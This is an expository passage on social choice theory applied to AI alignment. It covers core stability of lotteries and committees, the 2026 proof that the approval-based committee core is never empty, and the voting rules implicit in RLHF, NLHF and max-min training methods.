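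Outcomes that people value below zero cause a more serious problem. Suppose the four value A at −1, with everything else as before. The six still need at least 0.6 each, which requires at least a 1/9 chance of A. That leaves the four with at most 0.378 each, but they can claim 0.4 by putting their share on B. Every lottery is now open to objection, so the ex-ante core is empty. The proof fails because it requires the outsiders' ratios to be nonnegative, and the harm to the four makes those ratios negative when the six choose A.

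Setting the four's zero at A would make the core non-empty again. But maximizing the product would then give A the same 1/9 chance as in the original example, even though A now harms the four instead of merely giving them nothing. This is awkward for AI systems, since many disagreements about their conduct concern things that some people want and others consider harmful.

### After the draw

The residents' lottery is fair only before the draw. If the draw produces A, the four get 0, although their share of the decision was worth 0.4. If it produces C, the six get 0.55, although theirs was worth 0.6. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives a more extreme example from the division of private goods. One division is envy-free in expectation, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share, but has less than a 1 percent chance of being envy-free after the draw. Another is not envy-free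 in expectation but has a 99 percent chance of being so after the draw.

Repetition reduces the difference. If the model writes 900 letters, about 100 of them will ask for A, give or take about 10, and each group will get close to what it expected. With only nine letters, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them asks for A. *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025) proves a similar result for a principal who allocates public goods over many rounds. A policy that is approximately in the ex-ante core very probably leads to results that are approximately in the core afterwards, and the additional error shrinks with more rounds.

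An AI that makes many decisions for the same people can also do without lotteries. Fain, Munagala and Shah consider a group that must choose one option on each of several issues. They scale utilities so that each person's favourite single option is worth 1, add 1 to everyone's total and choose the combination of options with the largest product. No coalition can then use its proportional claim to gain more than 2 for every member. A gap of 2 matters little over a thousand issues, but with only two issues the guarantee is empty, since nobody's total can exceed 2. (Choosing a committee of fixed size raises the same difficulty, and Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, recently proved that a stable committee always exists when voters simply approve or reject candidates.)

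For a single decision, there may be no substitute for the lottery. If one organisation wants to publish a model's weights and another wants to keep them secret, any definite choice gives one of them nothing. A coin toss gives each half of what it wants in expectation, but publication is irreversible, and the loser may not care much that it had an even chance. The developer also has to stick to the result. If the four residents could demand a new draw whenever the model chose A, the model would always end up choosing C, and the six would no longer get the 0.6 that made the lottery stable.

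## Choosing a fixed number of models, principles or statements

A developer who can adopt several options at once needs a lottery less. The ten residents could give their model five written principles to follow, some for each camp. Developers already do something similar when they train a model on a constitution, a list of principles that its answers should respect. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such a list is itself the result of combining people's preferences. A developer could also train several reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, or publish several statements that together represent public opinion. Each of these tasks means choosing k items from a longer list.

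### Seats in proportion to numbers

Social choice theorists study this problem as a committee election. In an approval-based election, each voter approves any number of candidates, and a voter's utility is the number of candidates they approved who win a seat. With n voters and k seats, every n/k voters deserve one seat, so a coalition may propose t candidates if it has at least t × n/k members. The coalition blocks a committee if every member approves more candidates in the proposed set than in the whole committee. The core contains the committees that no coalition blocks.

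Suppose the six residents approve only principles that favour closing streets to cars, and the four approve only principles that favour keeping them open. With five principles to choose, every two residents are entitled to one, so the core requires three principles for the six and two for the four. If the split were four to one, the four residents could propose two of their own principles, and each would have two principles they approve instead of one.

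With only one seat, only the whole electorate is large enough to claim it, so the committee core hardly constrains the choice of a single model. The core also depends on strict blocking, which counts an objection only if every member of the coalition gains. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026) mentions an election with two seats and four voters who each approve a different candidate. The two voters who miss out can always propose one of their own favourites, so that one gains and the other loses nothing. If such objections counted, the core would be empty.

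A committee can look reasonable and still be open to objection, as in the example with four voters and eight seats in Peters's conference poster, *Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats*.

| Candidates | Voters who approve them |
|---|---|
| c₁ and c₂ | 1 and 2 |
| c₃ | 1 |
| c₄ | 2 |
| c₅ to c₁₀ | 3 and 4 |

Suppose every candidate except c₃ and c₄ wins a seat. Voters 1 and 2 then have two approved winners each, while voters 3 and 4 have six. Voters 1 and 2 are half of the electorate and deserve four seats, so they can propose c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄, which would give each of them three approved winners. Replacing c₁₀ with c₃ removes the objection, because voter 1 then already has every candidate they approve and can't gain more.

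### Partial answers before 2026

Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced the committee core in 2017. Each voting rule they studied sometimes chose a committee outside the core, and they left open whether every election has a committee in the core.

The most promising rule was Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. It gives a committee 1 point for each voter's first approved winner, ½ for the second, ⅓ for the third and so on, and chooses the committee with the most points. For the residents' five principles, the three-to-two split scores 6 × 1.83 + 4 × 1.5 = 17. The four-to-one split scores 16.5, because a fourth principle for the six residents adds only 6 × ¼ = 1.5, while a second one for the four adds 4 × ½ = 2.

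Peters (2025) proved in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that every PAV committee is in the core when there are at most seven seats. With eight seats, at least one PAV committee is in the core, but others tied with it may not be. In the example with four voters, the blocked committee ties with the one that replaces c₁₀ with c₃, and both score 7.9. With nine seats, in some elections no PAV committee is in the core.

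Becker and colleagues use an example to show why these failures happen. Three voters have to fill 18 seats. Voters 1 and 2 approve the same ten candidates and one more each, and voter 3 approves eight others. PAV elects the ten shared candidates and voter 3's eight. Replacing one of voter 3's winners with voter 1's extra candidate would lower the total score, because it would add 1/11 of a point and subtract 1/8. But voters 1 and 2 deserve twelve seats, which would give each of them eleven approved winners instead of ten. They lose out because they agree, as do supporters of a popular but limited option when a group maximises the product of utilities. Peters reports an earlier proof that every rule based only on voters' utilities fails the core in some election.

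Other researchers settled for approximations, in which a coalition needs several times its usual size before its objection counts. As Becker and colleagues recount, Jiang, Munagala and Wang proved in 2020 that a committee with no such objections always exists if coalitions must be 32 times their usual size, even for much more general preferences, or 16 times if voters only approve candidates. In 2025 Gao, Sun and Vondrák reduced the factor for approvals to 3.651. Lin and Wang reduced it to 2 in 2026, using a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s.

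These factors make a large difference to minorities. With a factor of 3.651, the four residents could not claim any of the five principles, because claiming one would take more than seven people. With a factor of 2, they could claim one principle but not their proportional share of two.

In *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) used a computer to search for a counterexample by looking for elections in which every committee comes as close as possible to being open to objection. They found none with up to seven candidates and any number of voters. Some committee of size k always left every coalition short of the size it needed to object, by at least 1/(k(k + 1)) of the electorate. They couldn't prove that this holds for larger elections.

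Becker and colleagues proved that a committee in the core exists for elections with at most seven different approval sets. For up to five, they start from a Lindahl equilibrium, which gives a committee in the core that may contain fractions of candidates. They round each voter's utility down to a whole number and prove that an ordinary committee can provide at least the rounded utilities. This ordinary committee is also in the core. If a coalition could block it, each member would get more than their rounded utility from the coalition's alternative. Utilities from ordinary committees are whole numbers, so each member would also get more than their original utility, and the coalition would have blocked the fractional committee too.

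The rounding can fail with six voters, and the cases of six and seven voters required a long computer enumeration. Together with Peters's results, this work showed that a counterexample would need at least eight different approval sets, 16 candidates and nine seats.

### Payments that rule out blocking

In September 2026, Becker and colleagues proved that the core is never empty. They did this by proving the same for the *core+*, a stricter version that also allows partial objections. A voter may join a coalition with, say, half of their weight, and the coalition may propose half a candidate. Partial objections give coalitions more ways to object, but they turn the search for an objection into a set of linear inequalities. By a standard result about such inequalities, either an objection exists or its absence can be proved with a set of numbers, which in this case describe payments.

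Give every voter a budget of 1 and let q = n/k. Voters pay only for winning candidates they approve, and each keeps some money in reserve. The payments must satisfy four conditions:

- P1: each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
- P2: a voter's reserve is at least as large as any single payment they make.
- P3: for each losing candidate, the reserves of the voters who approve it add up to less than q.
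- P4: no winning candidate receives more than q.

For the residents, q is 2. If the six have three principles and the four have two, each of the six can pay ¼ for each of their principles and keep ¼. Each principle then receives 1.5, and the reserves available for a fourth also add up to 1.5. Each of the four can pay ⅓ for each of their two principles and keep ⅓, which again satisfies all the conditions. With a four-to-one split, each of the four has only one principle to pay for and must keep at least ½ under P2. Their reserves then add up to at least 2, which violates P3 because they in effect have enough left to pay for the second principle they deserve.

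To see why these conditions rule out blocking, suppose a coalition S wants to replace the committee with another set of candidates, T. Imagine that each member pays for T as follows. For an approved candidate who was already on the committee, they pay what they paid before. For each approved newcomer, they pay an amount equal to their whole reserve. (This can take a member over budget, which doesn't matter, since nobody really pays.)

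Each member approves more candidates in T than on the committee, so they gain more newcomers than they lose winners. By P2, each newcomer receives at least as much from a member as any winner that member loses, and at least one extra newcomer receives an amount equal to the reserve. Each member therefore pays the candidates in T at least 1, and the coalition pays them at least |S| in total. A previous winner in T receives at most q, by P4, and a newcomer receives less than q, by P3, so the total is less than q × |T|. Therefore |S| is also less than q × |T|, and the coalition is too small to propose T.

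### Finding the payments

It remains to show that some committee always has such payments. PAV almost provides them. Let each voter with u approved winners pay 1/(u + 1) for each and keep the same amount. These payments always satisfy P1 and P2, and Becker and colleagues prove that they satisfy P3 whenever the committee has the highest PAV score. But they can violate P4. In the blocked committee from the example with eight seats, voters 1 and 2 each pay ⅓ for c₁ and ⅓ for c₂, so both candidates receive ⅔, which is more than q = ½.

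The committee that includes c₃ instead of c₁₀ avoids this overpayment if the voters pay unequal amounts. Voter 1 can pay 0.2 each for c₁ and c₂ and 0.3 for c₃, and keep 0.3. Voter 2 can pay 0.3 each for c₁ and c₂ and keep 0.4, which is too little to buy c₄. Then c₁ and c₂ each receive exactly ½.

Becker and colleagues therefore look for payments that are as equal as P4 allows, and they measure equality with a new quantity, *harmonic entropy*. Their Robin Hood operator adjusts a voter's reserve and payments when another candidate the voter approves joins the committee. It lowers the largest amounts to a common level and gives the money to the new candidate, with the level chosen so that the new candidate receives the same amount. For example, a voter with a reserve of ½ and payments of ⅓ and 1/6 ends up with a reserve of 5/18 and payments of 5/18, 1/6 and 5/18. After two more applications,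 the reserve and the five payments are all 1/6.

Harmonic entropy follows from two rules. A budget divided into d equal amounts, including the reserve, has the value 1 + ½ + … + 1/(d − 1), which is the same as the voter's PAV score. Each Robin Hood step raises the value by the largest amount before the step, which is the voter's reserve. We can therefore work backwards from the six equal amounts to find the value of ½, ⅓ and 1/6:

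2.283 − 0.5 − 0.278 − 0.208 = 1.297.

Three equal amounts would have the value 1.5, so unequal payments lower the score.

For every committee, the *harmonic entropy rule* finds the payments that satisfy P1, P2 and P4 and have the highest total value. This total is the committee's score, and the rule chooses the committee with the highest score. Its payments must also satisfy P3, since otherwise swapping one candidate for another would raise the score:

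1. Suppose P3 fails for some losing candidate, so that the reserves of its supporters add up to R, which is at least q. Add this candidate to the committee and apply the Robin Hood operator to each supporter. The total value rises by R.
2. The new candidate may now receive more than q. If so, mix the new payments with the old ones, giving the new ones a weight of q/R. The candidate then receives at most q. Because the value of a mixture is never below the weighted average of the values, the score still rises by at least q.
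3. The committee now has k + 1 members, so one has to go. Let voters spend their reserves on approved members who still receive less than q. All the voters together have only n to spend, so some member receives at most n/(k + 1).
4. Remove that member, and let each supporter keep the money they were paying for it as their new reserve. For each supporter this reverses a Robin Hood step, so the score falls by no more than the member was receiving.

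The swap adds at least n/k to the score and subtracts at most n/(k + 1), so the score rises. This is a contradiction, because the committee already had the highest score. In the residents' case, the first two steps would add at least 2 and the last two would subtract at most 1.67.

The argument works for any q above n/(k + 1), and Becker and colleagues extend it to coalitions that have more than n/(k + 1) members for each candidate they propose. This stronger version also confirms Berker and colleagues' pattern for elections of every size. An objecting coalition that proposes t candidates can then have at most t/(k + 1) of the voters, which is t/(k(k + 1)) less than the t/k it would need.

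### Computing and checking the result

Finding the committee with the highest score is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method for large elections. But the proof only uses swaps of single candidates, so a computer can start from any committee and keep making swaps that raise the score by at least a set amount. When no such swap remains, the committee is in the core. Becker and colleagues' bounds imply that choosing five principles takes at most 137 swaps, however many people vote.

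Checking somebody else's committee is harder. The problem is coNP-complete, and Peters notes that it remains hard even if each voter approves at most six candidates and each candidate has at most two supporters. Core+ is easier to check, because linear programming can find suitable payments or show that there are none. A developer who wants to show that a list of principles is stable could publish the payments with the list, and anyone with the approvals could check the four conditions by adding up numbers.

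The theorem has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long interactive session. Becker and colleagues had been looking for a better approximation, and the model first reached a factor of about 2.065. They kept asking it to improve the bound and try other approaches, and suggested aiming for core+. Two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, helped simplify the definitions and explain the argument.

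In *The Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, part of a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, Epoch AI had asked for an election with an empty core. The theorem shows that no such election exists. Epoch AI now lists the problem as solved by humans and AI together. Peters told Epoch AI that he doubted the team would have found the proof without GPT-6 Astra, but that the model didn't seem able to solve the problem from a simple prompt.

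### When people care about more than the number of approved items

The theorem measures a resident's satisfaction by the number of winners they approve, so it can't reflect how much they value a compromise. Suppose every principle favours A, B or C, each resident values a principle as much as the letter it favours, and these values add up. If the residents approve only their favourites, any selection in the core has three A principles and two B principles, which is worth 3 to each of the six and 2 to each of the four. But one A principle and four C principles would be worth 3.2 and 2.2, so all ten would prefer that selection.

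If everyone also approves the C principles, choosing five of them gives every resident the largest possible number of approved winners. But those five are together worth only 2.75 to each resident, and the six could claim three A principles, which are together worth 3 to each of them. A list of one A principle and four C principles would withstand both objections, but nobody could identify that list from the approvals.

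Asking people how much they value each item would avoid this, but then the core may be empty. In an example from Fain, Munagala and Shah, six people choose three items, so any two people deserve one item. The table shows how much three of them value items D, E and F. The other three have the same pattern of preferences over three other items, and neither group values the other's items.

| | D | E | F |
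|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Every choice of three items is blocked. One of the two groups gets at most one item, and its members' preferences form a Condorcet cycle, like those of the three organisations. If the group gets one item, two of its members prefer another and can claim it. If it gets none, any two members can claim an item they both value.

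The same objections arise in this example if each person uses only the best item available to them instead of adding up the items' values, because the losing group has at most one item. They also arise if people only rank the items and judge a set by its highest-ranked member.

In 2019, Xingyu Chen, Brandon Fain and colleagues studied a geometric version of this problem called proportionally fair clustering. People are points, the chosen items are centres, and everyone cares only about the distance to the nearest centre. If we replace the values 2, 1 and 0 in the table with distances of 1, 2 and 4, and put the two groups far apart, there are always two people who could both halve their distance by choosing another centre. Chen and colleagues found a method under which no group of n/k people can all reduce their distances by a factor of more than 1 + √2 (about 2.41).

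Differences in cost between items cause similar problems. Becker and colleagues report that the core can then be empty if people value each approved item at its cost. If each approved item counts as 1 regardless of cost, it is still unknown whether a core outcome always exists.

A developer therefore has to ask how people will use the items. Counting the items each person supports makes some sense for principles that all affect every answer, though it gives a rule about punctuation the same weight as a rule about weapons. It makes less sense for a set of statements if each person needs only one that expresses their view.

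### Statements that represent a public

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that each person needs one good statement. It uses a language model to condense many people's opinions into a short list of statements, chosen from all those the model could write, not just those that participants submit.

The method uses the language model to predict how well a given statement expresses a given person's view, and to write a statement that a group of a certain size will like. To produce k statements for n people, the method looks for a group of n/k people and a statement that makes the least satisfied of them as satisfied as possible. It adds the statement to the list, sets those people aside and repeats the search among everyone else.

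Fish and colleagues tried this with 100 US residents' opinions on abortion. GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 on a seven-point scale. The method produced five statements. The researchers assigned 20 people from a fresh sample of 100 residents to each statement, and the residents then rated the statements. Of these residents, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". These ratings show that people recognised their views, but they don't show that every group got the best statement it could have claimed.

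If the language model does both tasks perfectly, the method guarantees a property that Fish and colleagues call *balanced justified representation*. Each person is matched to one statement, and each statement has the same number of people, up to rounding. A group of n/k people can object only if another statement would give all of them at least a certain level of satisfaction that none of them has now. Under the core, they could object whenever another statement would make each of them more satisfied, even if their current levels of satisfaction differ.

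This difference makes the property achievable. In the example with D, E and F, suppose person 2 is matched to D, which they value at 1, and person 3 is matched to something they value at 0. Both would prefer E, which person 2 values at 2 and person 3 at 1. But person 2 already has a value of 1, which is all person 3 would get from E, so there is no level that both would reach for the first time. Their objection therefore doesn't count, though person 3 may think this is a poor reason to be left with nothing.

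Even with simple approvals, this property doesn't guarantee the core. Fish and colleagues describe six people who choose four statements. Persons 1, 2 and 3 all approve two statements, and persons 1 and 2 also approve a third. Each of the other three approves a single statement of their own. If the list contains the third statement and those three individual ones, only person 3 approves none of it, and one person is too few to object, so the list has the property. But persons 1, 2 and 3 are half of the group and deserve two of the four statements. Each of them would prefer the two that they all approve, so the list isn't in the core. Fish and colleagues also give an example of a list that is in the core but lacks the property.

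Fish and colleagues prefer precise statements to vague ones, even when the core rules the precise ones out, because a list of inoffensive statements tells readers little about what people think. Suppose two people choose two statements. Each has a precise statement that is worth 3 to them and 0 to the other, and there are two vague statements, each worth 2 to both people. If values add up, the two vague statements are worth 4 to each person and the two precise ones are worth 3, so together the two people would block the precise ones. The argument for choosing the precise statements anyway is good when the list is meant as a summary. It would be weaker if the list were a set of rules for one model, since both people would then have to live with both rules.

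Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, extend the method to lists with a limited total number of words. A group of x out of n people controls x/n of the words and can object if a statement within its share would give every member a level of satisfaction that none of them has reached. If nine out of ten people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, nine tenths of the text has to go to the majority's opinion. A list that gave both sides equal space could give everyone a statement they like but would mislead readers about how common each opinion is.

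Boehmer and colleagues also prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the language model makes larger errors. In tests on drug reviews and proposals for improving a city, their system did better than four alternatives on satisfaction and proportionality. They considered a version without the common level, in which any group with a large enough share could object whenever all its members preferred another statement. They rejected it because it may be impossible to satisfy and because deciding whether a suitable list exists is NP-hard.

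### Sets of reward models

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) choose a set of reward models to represent disagreement among annotators, the people who compare a model's answers for training. Their standard is *pairwise calibration*, which means that if 70 percent of annotators prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70 percent of the total weight should do so too.

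A small set of reward models can come close to this standard. Halpern and colleagues prove that the number needed for an average squared error of ε is at most proportional to 1/ε, however many annotators there are. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard even for a single question, so they use a heuristic that trains one reward model at a time, each to correct the error that the previous ones leave. On four datasets, two to four reward models matched the annotators' disagreement better than any single one could, and the improvement levelled off at about six.

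But calibration doesn't guarantee the core, because it uses only the percentage of people who prefer each answer in a pair, not which people they are. Suppose half the residents of a street rank three letters in the order A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Two reward models with these rankings and equal weights are perfectly calibrated, since the residents split evenly on every pair of letters. If each reward model is used to build a language model that writes its top-ranked letter, and residents can choose which language model to use, everyone gets their favourite.

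On another street, half the residents rank the letters C, A, B and the other half B, A, C. The residents again split evenly on every pair, so the same two reward models are still perfectly calibrated. But the residents who want C can get only A or B. As half the street, they deserve one of the two models, so they can block this pair by proposing a model that writes C. A method that uses only the percentages cannot distinguish the two streets. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that different populations can produce the same percentages, and aim only to match the percentages.

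Their treatment of outliers can also conflict with the core. They show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population much more often than the best possible one does, while keeping the set approximately calibrated. Suppose 80 percent of annotators agree on every comparison and the other 20 percent take the opposite side. A reward model for the majority disagrees with a random annotator 20 percent of the time, and one for the minority 80 percent of the time. If the limit is three times the lowest possible rate, the minority's model is removed, even though the core would entitle 20 percent of the annotators to one of five models. Removing it may be right if the minority wants something dangerous, but the calculation only measures how unusual their preferences are.

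A developer who records which annotator made each comparison could look directly for a set of models in the core. Halpern and colleagues suggest several uses for such a set, including picking a model from it at random for each answer. If each of the k models is equally likely to be picked, the probability that an annotator gets an answer from a model they approve is proportional to the number of these models they approve. The 2026 theorem assumes this utility, so the harmonic entropy rule would find a set that no coalition could block. If people instead chose their own model from the set, only the best one would matter to each person, and if their preferences formed cycles like those over D, E and F, every set could be open to objection.

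## Which alignment methods choose outcomes that a group could block

The usual way to train a language model on people's judgements uses one reward model, not several. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then looks for a score for each reply, its reward, so that the scores fit these choices as well as possible. Most developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It puts the chance that an annotator prefers reply y to reply z at

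σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

and r is the reward. Equal rewards give a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. Finally, the developer trains the language model to write replies with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model but, in theory, ends with the same language model.

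The formula gives each reply a single reward. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that it treats disagreement between annotators as noise around a shared truth. If annotators really want different things, fitting the rewards resolves their disagreement, so the method contains a voting rule even if nobody chose one.

### The voting rules inside three training methods

RLHF ranks replies by the voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. A reply's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random reply from those being compared. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any reward, the Bradley-Terry model ranks replies exactly by their Borda scores.

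The proof is short. At the best fit, no small change in a reply's reward makes the observed choices more likely. Raising r(y) raises the predicted chance that y wins each of its comparisons. The benefit is proportional to the average, over the replies z, of

(share of annotators who prefer y to z) − σ(r(y) − r(z)).

At the best fit this average is zero, so

Borda score of y = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)).

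The right-hand side is the same strictly increasing function of the reward for every reply, so the reply with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

On the street, the six residents rank the letters A, C, B and the four rank them B, C, A. If they always pick the letter they value more, the comparisons come out as follows.

| Letter | Prefer it to A | Prefer it to B | Prefer it to C | Borda score | Majorities won |
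|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 2 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 6 | – | 0.5 | 1 |

The fitted rewards are about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B. Training can magnify these small differences. Suppose the original model was equally likely to write any of the three letters. With a strong penalty for changing, the trained model might write A 43 percent of the time. If the penalty were a tenth as strong, this would rise to 93 percent, and each of the four would expect less than 0.04. Without a penalty, the trained model always writes A.

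Real reward models calculate rewards from features of the text, so they can't adjust one reply's reward without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues report a 2024 result by Luise Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model that adds up weighted features can rank one reply below another even when every annotator prefers the first. All the annotators together could block that outcome. It can happen because the weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so features that matter in many comparisons can override the unanimous preference.

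Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of replies before they fit the rewards. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. The outcome in the street example stays the same because A wins both of its contests.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), a newer method, uses the comparisons directly instead of turning them into rewards. It looks for a model whose replies annotators would prefer at least half the time when compared with any other model's. For a single prompt, and without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn developed in the 1980s. If one reply beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery mixes the replies in the cycle. For the three organisations with cyclic preferences, it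 gives policies X, Y and Z equal chances, and no coalition with a proportional share can improve on that. The residents' majorities form no cycle, so the model always writes A.

### Who can object to each rule's choice

Researchers also propose rules for stated purposes. A utilitarian rule maximises total utility. A max-min rule maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. Random dictatorship picks a person at random and chooses that person's favourite option. Population-proportional alignment is designed to choose each option with probability proportional to the number of people who like it best, even when the developer has only comparisons pooled across people.

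With proportional shares, each of the six can claim 0.6 and each of the four can claim 0.4. The table shows the result of applying every rule to the street, without any penalty for changing the model.

| Rule | What the model writes | Each of the six | Each of the four | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A | 1 | 0 | The four |
| Borda (RLHF) | A | 1 | 0 | The four |
| Copeland (majority labels) | A | 1 | 0 | The four |
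| Maximal lottery (NLHF) | A | 1 | 0 | The four |
| Max-min | C | 0.55 | 0.55 | The six |
| Random dictatorship | A 60%, B 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | All ten |
| Population-proportional alignment | A 3/7, B 2/7, C 2/7 | 0.586 | 0.443 | The six, and all ten |
| Nash welfare lottery | A 1/9, C 8/9 | 0.6 | 0.489 | Nobody |

All ten can object to random dictatorship because a 20 percent chance of A and an 80 percent chance of C would give the six 0.64 each and the four 0.44 each. They could also object to population-proportional alignment because the Nash welfare lottery is better for all of them.

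In the street example, the rules fail for different reasons, and someone who prefers one of them to the core can point to an advantage it offers in return. A single example can't show how often each rule fails.

### What maximising the total has in its favour

The best-known argument for adding up utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It has three assumptions:

- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
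- Society's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility.
- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is too.

Society must therefore rank lotteries by a weighted sum of people's utilities. By the third assumption, the social value of a lottery depends only on everyone's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two lotteries averages each person's expected utility and, by the second assumption, also averages the social value. A function whose value at the average of any two inputs is the average of its values at those inputs must be a weighted sum plus a constant, and the constant doesn't affect the ranking.

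*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses this theorem to justify maximising weighted sums when training models on each person's preferences. But the theorem doesn't fix the weights. On the street, A has the highest sum if everyone counts equally. If each of the four counted about 1.23 times as much as each of the six, A, C and every lottery between them would tie. With slightly more weight on the four, C would win.

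No set of weights makes a lottery between A and C better than both letters, because the value of a lottery is always an average of the values of its outcomes. Someone who thinks the Nash welfare lottery is strictly better than getting either letter for certain therefore has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. They would most naturally reject the assumption that society must follow expected utility, arguing that giving each side a chance can be fairer than any definite choice. A utilitarian would reply that the six and the four end up with one letter whether or not a lottery picks it.

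Methods that use only comparisons can't always find the outcome with the highest total utility. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the possible loss by a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that people's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))). The higher β is, the more reliably people pick what they value more.

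If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5, where people choose their favourite over their least liked option 99 percent of the time, the bound on distortion is about 2.5. NLHF achieves this bound and so guarantees about 39 percent of the best average. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice NLHF's, and it can grow exponentially with β once the developer limits how far the model may change. If the pairs of replies being compared aren't drawn independently, RLHF's distortion may have no limit.

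Inconsistent choices are useful here because they show how much people care. Suppose C were worth 0.95 to all the residents and β were 5. The six would prefer A to C only slightly, and would pick A 56 percent of the time. The four would almost always pick C. C would win 66 percent of all comparisons, so RLHF and NLHF would both choose it. If the residents never made mistakes, A would win 60 percent of the comparisons, and the model would write a letter worth 6 in total instead of 9.5.

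These guarantees cover only the average, so a method can meet them and still leave the four with nothing. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend NLHF's guarantee to every group on a list that the developer draws up in advance, even if the groups overlap. Their method learns a single model whose answers to a person depend on which groups that person belongs to. With enough comparisons, each group's average utility is at least the same fraction of what the best single lottery for that group would give it. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group fell from 1.28 under NLHF to 1.08.

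For β = 5, a group of any size is guaranteed about 39 percent of what it would get if it controlled the whole decision. That is more than a proportional share for a small group, but less than the 60 percent that the six could claim. The guarantee rises to nearly 100 percent if almost all of a group's members have the same favourite, as they do in both the group of six and the group of four. These guarantees depend on giving different people different answers, which a chatbot can often do, but the residents have to send the council one letter.

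Comparing whole models raises the same problem. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) find in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that maximal lotteries can favour models that work very badly for some groups of users. They propose lotteries that do as well as possible under plausible shifts in the preference data. This protects groups that the data underrepresent, but it doesn't give each group a share in proportion to its size.

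### What the worst off can expect

Max-min methods address the complaint that the four get nothing. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a model for whichever group of annotators it satisfies least.

The rule's choice does not depend on the size of each group. If nine residents wanted A and one wanted B, it would still choose C, although the nine could claim 0.9 each and get only 0.55. Whether that is a fault depends on the stakes. Nine people's convenience may be a poor reason to let a model defame the tenth, but a minority hardly needs such strong protection in disagreements about tone or length.

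A developer can also limit the harm without considering only the worst off. Wojtowicz and colleagues study methods that maximise total utility while keeping each person or group above a chosen minimum. Max-min is the special case in which that minimum is as high as possible. In the street example, suppose the developer requires at least 0.4 for each of the four. The highest total then comes from a lottery with a 3/11 chance of A and an 8/11 chance of C. The six get about 0.67 each, and the total falls from 6 to 5.64.

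This lottery is in the ex-ante core, at the end of the range that is best for the six, so a utilitarian rule with the right minimum can pass the test here. It passes because the street has only two camps and each camp agrees on a favourite. If a coalition's members have different favourites but share a second choice, protecting each camp separately may not prevent the coalition from blocking the outcome.

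### Chances in proportion to support

Random dictatorship gives residents no reason to lie, because a resident's answer matters only if they are drawn, and then they do best by naming their true favourite. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the rule keeps these properties when a model makes many decisions, and that a single model can reproduce the rule's average effect on everyone's welfare.

The price is that it ignores compromises, since a resident who wins the draw has no reason to choose C.

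Pooled comparisons don't contain enough information to carry out random dictatorship. Suppose that on another street of ten residents, four rank the letters C, B, A from best to worst, two rank them A, C, B and four rank them A, B, C. Six prefer A to B, six prefer A to C and six prefer C to B, exactly as on the original street. But here four people like C best and nobody likes B best, so random dictatorship would give C a 40 percent chance, compared with no chance on the original street.

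In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore look for the best approximation that uses only the percentages. They take each option's worst result against any other option, which limits the share of residents who can like it best. For example, at most 40 percent can like C best, because 60 percent prefer A to it. The limits are 60 percent for A and 40 percent each for B and C. These limits add up to 140 percent, so dividing each by 1.4 gives the probabilities in the table.

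Kim and colleagues judge rules by four conditions:

- *Monotonicity*: an option never loses probability because people rank it higher.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the rule favours the preferred one.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: an option's probability is at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. The fraction may depend on the population, but it has to be above zero.
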